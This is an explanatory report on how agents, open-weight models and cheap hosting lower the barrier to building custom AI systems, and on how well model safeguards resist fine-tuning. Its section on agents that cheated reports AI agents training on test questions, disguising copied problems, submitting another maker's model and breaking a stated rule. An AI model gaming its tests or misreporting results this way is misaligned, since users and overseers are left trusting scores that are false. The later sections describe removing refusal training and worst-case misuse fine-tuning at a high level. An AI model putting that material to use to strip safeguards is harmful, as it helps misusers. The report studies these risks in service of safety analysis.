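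The rules banned training on the test questions, changing the grading software, and submitting a different model. A separate AI model checked for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the untrained model's score.

The best agent in March 2026 was Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares its scores, averaged over the four models, with those of the base models and the makers' own fine-tuned versions.

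| Test | Base model, question only | Base model, shown examples | Best agent's models | Makers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Python coding (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
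| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The average gives more weight to tests on which the makers' own training raised scores less, so competition mathematics counts about three times as much as function calling. Even so, the agent's entire lead over base models given a few worked examples in the prompt comes from function calling. On the other six tests, the agent did slightly better on two and worse on four. Its science score of 25.5% is about what guessing would give.

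The rise from 7.5% is also less impressive than it looks. Base models often fail because they put answers in the wrong format, which is why they scored well below chance on the science test. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing such problems, but thought going far beyond that would take more advanced methods.

Agents did much better on some narrow targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent trained Hugging Face's SmolLM3 to score 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's own version. The makers had used far more computing power, but they also wanted their models to chat, write code and follow safety rules, while the agent had only one thing to optimise. Someone who wants a custom model for one job also has a single goal, so the 89% is more informative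 for them than the 23.2%.

Results varied a lot between runs. The agent running GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling with a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points, so the same request could produce an excellent model or a useless one. The agent software also affected scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's agent software and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

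In one of the ten-hour runs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python. It found a public dataset, wrote a LoRA training script, filtered out examples that resembled the test and started training on the remaining 203,178. Nearly six hours later, the job hit a time limit when it was 38% complete and needed nine more hours. The agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing configuration file and got a score of 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent had coped with every technical problem, but an experienced person would have seen in the first few minutes that the original job could not finish in time.

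That run cost $4.62 in API fees. Rank and colleagues report fees "per run" of $600–750 for Opus 4.6 and under $35 for GPT-5.2, but those figures apparently cover all 28 combinations. If so, a single job cost $21 to $27 with Opus 4.6 and less than $1.25 with GPT-5.2, plus up to $30 for the GPU.

Scores rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later. A later version of *PostTrainBench*, for ICML 2026, reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. Stronger models have come out since then, so the best score is probably higher now.

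### Agents that cheated

Some agents raised their scores without making the model better at the task. In a later audit, Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 of these cases in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, loaded all 448 science questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to the test. Opus 4.6 copied coding problems into its training data and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished model in place of its own and noted this in a comment in the script.

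In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with the OpenAI account provided for grading. It did so anyway after several hours and many bad results. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text available to the model. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent altered the grading software.

The cheating complicates the best-known result, the 89% on function calling. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced that score, also broke the rules on the same test with three of the four base models, partly because the public copy of the test questions is named "train". Runs caught cheating received the base model's score, so the 89% run must have passed the check. But the checker was an AI model, and Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss violations.

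The danger for an ordinary user is a model that only looks finished. An agent that trains the model on the test data will report a high score, but the model will then do badly on real requests. A user who asked only for a high score cannot know this in advance.

### What a person could still add

Later in 2026, *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 recorded runs from PostTrainBench to study where agents go wrong. It separated execution, such as fixing bugs and adjusting settings, from strategy, which covers the training method, data source and order of training stages.

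Lim and colleagues judged the agents reliable at execution. On average, agents repaired their own failures and improved on the base model in all seven tests. This judgment needs some qualification, because the researchers could confirm that training had started in only 900 runs, or two-thirds of the total. Their strict counting rule may have missed some runs that did start, but a third is a lot to leave out of a claim about reliability.

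Strategy was the agents' weak point. They chose a method before seeing any results and changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 steps (2.1%) from one training run to the next. The choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started with full fine-tuning and Codex with methods such as LoRA, whether the task was mathematics or creative writing.

To find out what would help, Lim and colleagues ran new experiments with one base model and three tests. They first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal for its results, a library of advice drawn from popular training software, and a second agent that diagnosed each new version of the model. The average score rose from 33.3% to 48.6%, compared with 62.8% for the maker's version. On Python coding it rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, close to the maker's 66.5%. So people can write down a good deal of practical expertise once and give it to any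 agent, as Hugging Face did with its package.

The agent adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy.

Next, the researchers took a copy of a half-finished run, told the agent to switch to a particular alternative method, and compared the result with what the agent had achieved on its own. The switch raised the score on all three tests, by up to 17.44 points on school mathematics. When they asked the agent only to reconsider its approach, without naming an alternative, it kept the old approach every time.

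That contrast matters for the skill barrier because the instruction that worked came from researchers who could tell that the current method had stalled and knew what to try instead. Anyone could have typed "reconsider your approach", which achieved nothing. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers ran each test only once and chose both when to intervene and what to suggest. The experiment shows that a better method existed, but not how often an expert would find it.

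Newer models did not obviously solve the problem. In preliminary runs, Lim and colleagues found Opus 4.6 more reliable than Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, because the newer models gave erratic results or trained on test material. The choice of agents is widening, though. In the same software, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, a Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights, averaged 32.5%, almost the same as Opus 4.6. Someone who wants help training a model for misuse may therefore not need an agent from a company that can watch what they are doing.

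### OpenAI leaves the business

While agents were making fine-tuning easier, OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service, one of the best known. According to *Deprecations*, the company's official list of withdrawals, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

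Existing custom models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It has scheduled several of those base models for retirement on 23 October 2026. Customers can't take the weights elsewhere, although they could with an open-weight model.

Sawers and NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* both quote the email in which OpenAI explained the closure to developers. The company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers needed fine-tuning. Neither article quotes a safety reason, and the official list gives no reason. Nothing in this record supports describing the closure as a measure against misuse.

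The explanation is plausible. In PostTrainBench, even with small models, putting a few examples in the prompt worked about as well on most tests as having an agent train the model for ten hours. OpenAI's service had also fallen behind. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that it offered only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were about a year old by then. Others may have found it less useful for the same reason. Another participant guessed that OpenAI was short of GPUs, but offered no evidence.

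Developers can still fine-tune models through other companies. Sawers reports that Google offers fine-tuning for its Gemini models and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft still had instructions for its own fine-tuning service in May 2026. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss sees a few firms with their own machine-learning teams training models more than ever, while most developers now work on the prompts, tools and tests around a model they leave unchanged.

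The closure is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to get a custom system. An honest customer can often write a better prompt instead. A would-be misuser loses an easy way to get a strong custom model, but OpenAI could inspect the training data used that way. The decision does not affect open-weight models or the agents that can fine-tune them.

### The skills that remain

Choosing the data is still difficult, because training can work perfectly on the wrong examples. *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages* (Willison, 2023) describes how Ross Lazerowitz spent $83.20 training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 140,000 of his own workplace chat messages. When he asked the model for a 500-word blog post, it replied, "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning." The model had learned from his messages to respond as he would to a colleague's request.

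Agents can search for data, but somebody has to check what they find. klaudymeatballs, an anonymous engineer who doesn't train models at work, tried to train one entirely by prompting an agent. The engineer afterward warned others to check public datasets thoroughly before using them, and to build their own tests because published ones were inconsistent.

The agents in PostTrainBench didn't have to decide what counted as success, because each was given a scored test. In ordinary use, nobody supplies one. OpenAI tells customers in its guide to build their tests before paying for any training, and to hold back some examples that the model never sees. *Is Fine-Tuning Still Valuable?*, an article for practitioners, says effective fine-tuning is impossible without such a system. A test for function calling is easy to write, because a command either matches the right one or doesn't. Testing health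 advice is much harder and requires someone who knows what good advice is.

A person also has to notice when a job can't finish in time, a method has stopped improving, or a score comes from memorised answers. Agents are getting better at some of this. Lim and colleagues tested three aids, and the most useful was an agent that diagnosed each new version. Removing it lowered the score on Python coding by 20 points. This agent could report that a method had stalled, but the main agent carried on regardless.

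PostTrainBench and Hugging Face's demonstration show that software can do most of the technical work, but neither put an untrained person in charge, so they don't show that a novice would end up with a model that does the job. How much a novice's lack of skill matters depends on the model's purpose. Anyone who writes fluently can judge whether a model's scam emails are convincing and keep adjusting the training examples until they are, but someone who knows no chemistry can't tell a correct answer from a mistake stated confidently.

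## Running a model and giving it tools

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. To use it, someone needs a computer with enough memory to hold the weights and a program that loads them, feeds in each request and returns the answer. To search the web or edit files, the model also needs software that connects it to tools.

### Memory and speed

Memory limits what a home computer can run, just as it limits fine-tuning. CodeSOTA's *Local AI model fit for RTX 5090 32GB* gives the example of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 35 billion weights. At 6 bits each, the weights take up 26.3 GB, so they fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, and leave less than 6 GB for everything else. The model uses much of that space to store values about the text it has already read, so a long conversation can fill it.

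Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. It reportedly has 2.8 trillion weights, 80 times as many.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Cards that hold the 4-bit version | Price of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | One 32 GB gaming card | About $2,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Eighteen 80 GB data-centre cards | About $450,000 |

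The card prices, $2,000 for the RTX 5090 and at least $25,000 for an H100, come from *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The total for Kimi K3 leaves out servers, electricity and memory for the text. Anyone can download the model for free, but few people could run it at a useful speed.

Speed depends on how fast the computer can read the weights, because it has to read every weight it uses each time it produces a token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. The Alibaba model uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion, or 2.25 GB at 6 bits per weight. The RTX 5090 can read 1,800 GB a second, so it could produce at most about 800 tokens a second. Real speeds are much lower, but still fast enough for one person to use comfortably.

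A person willing to wait can run a model much too big for their graphics card by reading its weights from a solid-state drive. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses about 55 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight it takes up 550 GB, which fits on an ordinary drive. A drive that reads 7 GB a second would take about four seconds to load the weights for each token, so a 1,000-token answer would take over an hour. That may be tolerable for a single question, but an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens would need more than four days.

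### Home servers left open

For a single user, the software is the easy part of running a model. Ollama, a free program from 2023, installs like any other application and can download and start a model with one command. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* warns that production-grade systems still take expertise in choosing hardware, optimising the model and running the server. One person with a laptop mostly doesn't need the expertise that a company serving thousands of customers does.

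Security researchers provide some evidence of how many people run their own models by scanning the internet for servers that accept requests from anyone. In September 2025, Cisco reported finding more than 1,100 open Ollama servers, about a fifth of which had models ready to use. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 in 130 countries, after 293 days of scanning. Nearly half of those could call tools. The longer search probably explains more of the difference between the two counts than growth does.

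By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer. The owners of these servers, or whoever packaged the software for them, had changed that setting without adding a password. A professional would be less likely to do that, so the surveys suggest that many of the owners are amateurs, but they don't prove it because a scan can't show who owns a machine or what they use it for. The totals are also rough, because scans can count a home connection several times if its address changes, and they miss models that only their owners can reach.

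### Renting instead of buying

Someone who can't afford the hardware can rent it. Beam charged $1.30 an hour for an 80 GB card in July 2026, so the eighteen cards for Kimi K3 would cost about $23 an hour at that rate. The customer would still have to set up the model across all of them.

Paying a host that already runs the model is much simpler. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's prices for this newer model as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Artificial Analysis) reports an average cost of $2.11 per task on Artificial Analysis' own tests. The $450,000 for Kimi K3's cards would pay for about 213,000 such tasks.

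Hosts can charge so little because many customers share the same cards, which would otherwise sit idle most of the day. Prices are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a job that costs $10 now will cost $1 to $2 in a year.

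As with a fine-tuning service, the customer gives up privacy. Someone who wants to misuse a model therefore often has to choose between a strong model on someone else's machines and a weaker one on their own.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, which they calculate by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Epoch AI, a research group, did this for models that fit on one gaming graphics card, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) covers open-weight models of any size. Two other estimates cover only hacking skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an Epoch AI index, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

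| Estimate | Open-weight models | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Small enough for one RTX 5090 | General | 6–12 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

Epoch AI's figure for gaming cards is longer than Raschka's partly because a small model has to match much larger ones. In its data, a 30-billion-weight Alibaba model from late July 2025 scored 53 on a general index, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, which came out less than eight months earlier. The small model scored lower than o1 on a set of hard science questions, 71% against 75%. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

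That estimate is now over a year old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's work up to late October 2026, has no newer one for gaming cards. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 already trailed the best closed models when it came out in June 2026, so his forecast implies a longer lag than Epoch AI's estimate, though he called it conservative.

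The three-month lag that Raschka describes was 93 days on 3 December, measured from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the level of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so it depends on the date of measurement. It also depends on the country, since the best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

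A short lag can also hide a large difference in quality. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, counting from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, combined a different set of tests and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December. Both can be right, because Raschka looks for the first closed model that matched *or exceeded* the open model's score. If GPT-4o scored well above every earlier model, Llama could score anywhere between the previous best and GPT-4o and still count as 71 days behind.

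The hacking estimates come from narrower tests. AISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks that each need a particular skill, and by nearly seven months on simulated attacks that a model must carry out alone over many steps. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

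Barry's estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so it may differ from Raschka's partly because of the choice of model. The choice of tests may also contribute. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months when the questions are public but by 8 to 10 months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident. Someone planning to use an open-weight model for a new purpose should probably expect the longer lag.

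In public tests of general ability, the gap is about three to four months. Epoch AI found a gap of about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months between January and May 2026. These figures compare only public models, and developers may have stronger ones in private.

A model can be half a year behind and still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. The lag is the time defenders have to prepare after a closed model shows a new ability and before people can get that ability in a model that nobody can withdraw.

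### From AutoGPT to working agents

An agent framework runs a model in a loop. It sends the model a goal and a list of tools, each with a short description. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search. The framework runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

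The basic loop was already popular in 2023. LangChain, an open-source library, gave programmers ready-made parts for connecting models to documents and tools. AutoGPT went further by letting people type in a goal for GPT-4 to pursue by itself. It drew a great deal of attention but often failed, repeating the same search, losing track of its plan or carrying on from a mistake.

A modest improvement in a model can make an unreliable agent useful, because the risk of failure compounds with each step. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the job, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per step, a 20-step job succeeds 36% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time, and the number of steps the agent can take before its chance of success falls to 50% rises from about 13 to about 69. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the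 formula underestimates how often they succeed.

Coding agents such as Claude Code, released in 2025, use much the same loop. When a program fails, it usually produces an error message that the agent can read, which helps the agent recover. Personal agents followed, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. Criminals have also started using agents.

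The best-known measure of the change comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an agent attempt each task several times. It fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

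Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The estimated doubling time is about 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase each year.

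Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 27 hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do everything a person can do in that time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

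The trend is more certain than the exact time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be as low as 12 or as high as 62.

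It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and the people it times know no more about the background than a new freelancer would. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own update included some tasks that call for judgment. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

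Even if Naam is right about research work, setting up a custom AI system is closer to METR's tasks, because it is easy to check whether the server starts and whether the tool returns the right file. A beginner can now hand this sort of work to a coding agent.

### Instructions in place of training

Better agents also mean that fewer people need to fine-tune anything. In 2023, a small firm that wanted an assistant to answer questions about its products might have fine-tuned a model on old customer emails. In 2026 it can write a page of instructions, attach the manuals and give the model a search tool. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, which Artificial Analysis estimates is about 1,500 pages.

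For many jobs, giving a model a manual is better as well as easier than fine-tuning it. LoRA is weak at teaching a model a large body of facts, while a model given a manual can look them up. If the manual is wrong, someone can correct a sentence and the next answer changes. If a better model comes out, the firm can move its instructions over in an afternoon, whereas a LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained on.

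Instructions cost money each time the model processes them. At 100,000 requests a day, 5,000 tokens of instructions add 500 million tokens a day, which would cost $1,000 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price. Moonshot's 90% discount on repeated text cuts that to about $100. A small fine-tuned model that needs no instructions would soon be cheaper. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) accordingly predicts that open models will spread in repetitive work and that investment in models built for one field will grow. Fine-tuning still makes sense for such heavy use, but most individuals never make that many requests.

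So the barrier to building a custom system can fall without anyone training a model. The person mostly needs to be able to explain a job clearly. They already have the documents that serve as data, and a host supplies the computers.

Instructions don't change a model's weights, so they don't remove any refusal training. But safeguards barely affected AISI's results with the two open-weight models it tested, even though AISI hadn't fine-tuned either one. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined one of the short hacking tasks.

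## Tests on models: whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can build two kinds of protection into them: refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and pretraining-data filtering, which limits what the model learns. Protections outside the weights, such as a program that scans requests for signs of misuse, do little because anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them off.

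Researchers test both kinds of safeguard by training the model further, then checking its refusals and its abilities. They have to check these separately because a model is of little use to a poisoner unless it contains the relevant chemistry knowledge and no longer refuses to provide it.

### Why refusals are shallow

Refusal training uses far less data than pretraining, and it changes the model's behaviour while leaving its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes such changes as a "wrapper" around largely unchanged abilities. A little more training can undo these changes.

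Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) took two small models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. They fine-tuned each model separately on two collections of about 14,600 ordinary questions and instructions with harmless answers, and repeated every run five times. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, and found that fine-tuning substantially raised the number fulfilled in every case. A company that trains a model on its own documents could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

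To find out why, Fraser and colleagues had the Meta model answer the same questions, then trained it on its own answers. This time its refusals held up much better. The damage seems to come more from new material, which moves the weights away from where refusal training left them, than from fine-tuning itself.

The size of the damage is hard to measure precisely. Runs that differed only in their random starting point could produce a model that fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests or one that fulfilled 82%. The count also treats any substantial answer as a failure of the safeguards. In one example, the Meta model was counted as fulfilling a request for hate speech even though the text it wrote was essentially harmless.

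Someone who sets out to remove refusals can go much further. In 2023, researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1% for less than $200. By 2026, most people who want such a model don't have to pay even that, because others have already made them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Removing refusals doesn't have to make a model less capable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that when OpenAI tried this on its own gpt-oss model, refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero while scores on general tests held up.

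### What tamper resistance can achieve

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards by changing its weights. Researchers measure it in training steps (each step is one update to the weights), in tokens of training text, or in the price of the computing. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at most make the job laborious.

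Most attempts to make safeguards survive changes to the weights add protection after pretraining. Some train the model to keep its refusals, and others try to erase dangerous knowledge it has already learned (unlearning). A 2025 review by O'Brien and colleagues found that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo the existing techniques. Tests reported in 2026 again found the published defences weak. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) still called the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

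There is also a ceiling on what any such defence can achieve, because nobody needs to spend more on undoing a safeguard than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch. As a rule of thumb, training takes about this many calculations:

C = 6 × N × D

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.3 × 10²² calculations per model. Training one would cost about $75,000 at $4 an hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100 cards. If the cost halved every nine months, as Chan and colleagues assumed for GPT-4 in 2023, it would fall below $5,000 in three years. For a model this small, even a perfect safeguard only delays misuse. A leading model would cost much more to train from scratch.

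Existing defences are far below that ceiling. A few hundred training steps cost very little, so a defence that withstands only that many works mainly when the misuser lacks the skill to set up the training, work out why it failed and try again. PostTrainBench showed that coding agents can now do much of this work, so little of the barrier remains except the cost of computing.

That is a good argument against relying on ignorance of machine learning, but the time and money needed to remove a safeguard still matter. Some people who would misuse a model act on impulse or have little money, and every extra evening of work gives them another chance to give up. An AI agent asked to do the work may refuse, and if it runs on a company's service, it may leave a record. Agents also tend to continue with a method that has stalled, which matters more when a safeguard takes thousands of steps to undo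 than when it takes fifty.

The bigger weakness in the case for making safeguards harder to remove is that only one person has to remove them. Once somebody has posted an altered open-weight model, everyone else can download it without any skill. How well a safeguard deters removal therefore depends on who wants to remove it. Many people with no bad intentions dislike refusals and are happy to publish a model without them. Far fewer would want to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and share it with strangers, so a safeguard that is equally hard to remove probably protects more in that case.

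### How often models refuse to begin with

The value of a refusal safeguard also depends on how well it works before anyone tampers with it. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, tested this in a pilot published in July 2026. It sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers.

The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. About a third of all the answers gave help beyond what an ordinary web search would find.

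Two of the 27 models were copies altered to remove their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If every model answered the same number of requests, excluding these two raises the overall refusal rate only to about 61%, so models with their safeguards in place still failed to refuse outright in roughly four cases out of ten.

Unaltered open-weight models sometimes ranked as safe as closed ones or safer. The two that ranked safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. But Falcon3's ranking applies only to the version its developer published.

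The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has listed, used only text, and asked each question once. A real user can rephrase a question or keep pressing, so the results probably understate how much help a persistent person could get. The overall refusal rate also depends on which 27 models the organisation chose, and two altered models are too few to represent the thousands that exist. A model that complies may still give a wrong answer, because removing a model's refusals can make it less accurate.

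### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI acted as a skilled attacker to find out what one could add to the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who knows machine learning, has good training systems, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker could not build a similar model from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further.

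OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It then compared this model with o3, its closed model, which it had judged below the level it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level when it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than OpenAI's rough baseline for human experts. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 on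 average.

The gains in hacking were minimal. Scores on professional-level contest problems rose by no more than chance could explain and stayed below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that its model would need 367 attempts at each contest problem to reach a 75% success rate. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code in private, but they would be hard to hide on a live system.

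Results differed between biology and hacking partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals revealed no new hacking ability. In biology, most of the improvement came from ending refusals and giving the model web access. When the model failed at hacking, the cause was usually a general fault, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or dropping a promising approach too early. A few more weeks of specialist training don't easily fix such faults in a model already trained extensively as an agent.

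OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not advance them significantly. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the net new harm as "limited".

This is fairly strong evidence about gpt-oss, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods and budget. OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But the study may have fallen short of a true worst case, because the specialist datasets were small and OpenAI did not try training the model on the dangerous documents it had filtered out before pretraining.

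The finding is much weaker evidence about later models, because the main obstacle in hacking was the model's limited general ability as an agent, and that ability has improved greatly since. The same fine-tuning applied to one of the best open-weight models of late 2026 would start with a far more capable agent.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A misuser can recover knowledge that a model has but refuses to share. O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when the model never learns it. They pretrained several models, one on ordinary text and the others on text they had filtered to remove biology related to dangerous pathogens.

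The filter first searched every document for words from a long list. The stricter version removed any document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the total. A less strict version, used in the last part of pretraining, ran those documents through a small AI model and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

The researchers tested for the missing knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to dangerous work but harmless in itself. Random guessing among four options should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format the filtered models scored at about chance, while their scores on subjects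 outside biology did not fall.

The filtering then withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much training as the defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the missing knowledge. The same kind of fine-tuning quickly made the main rival method, circuit breaking, ineffective. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics.

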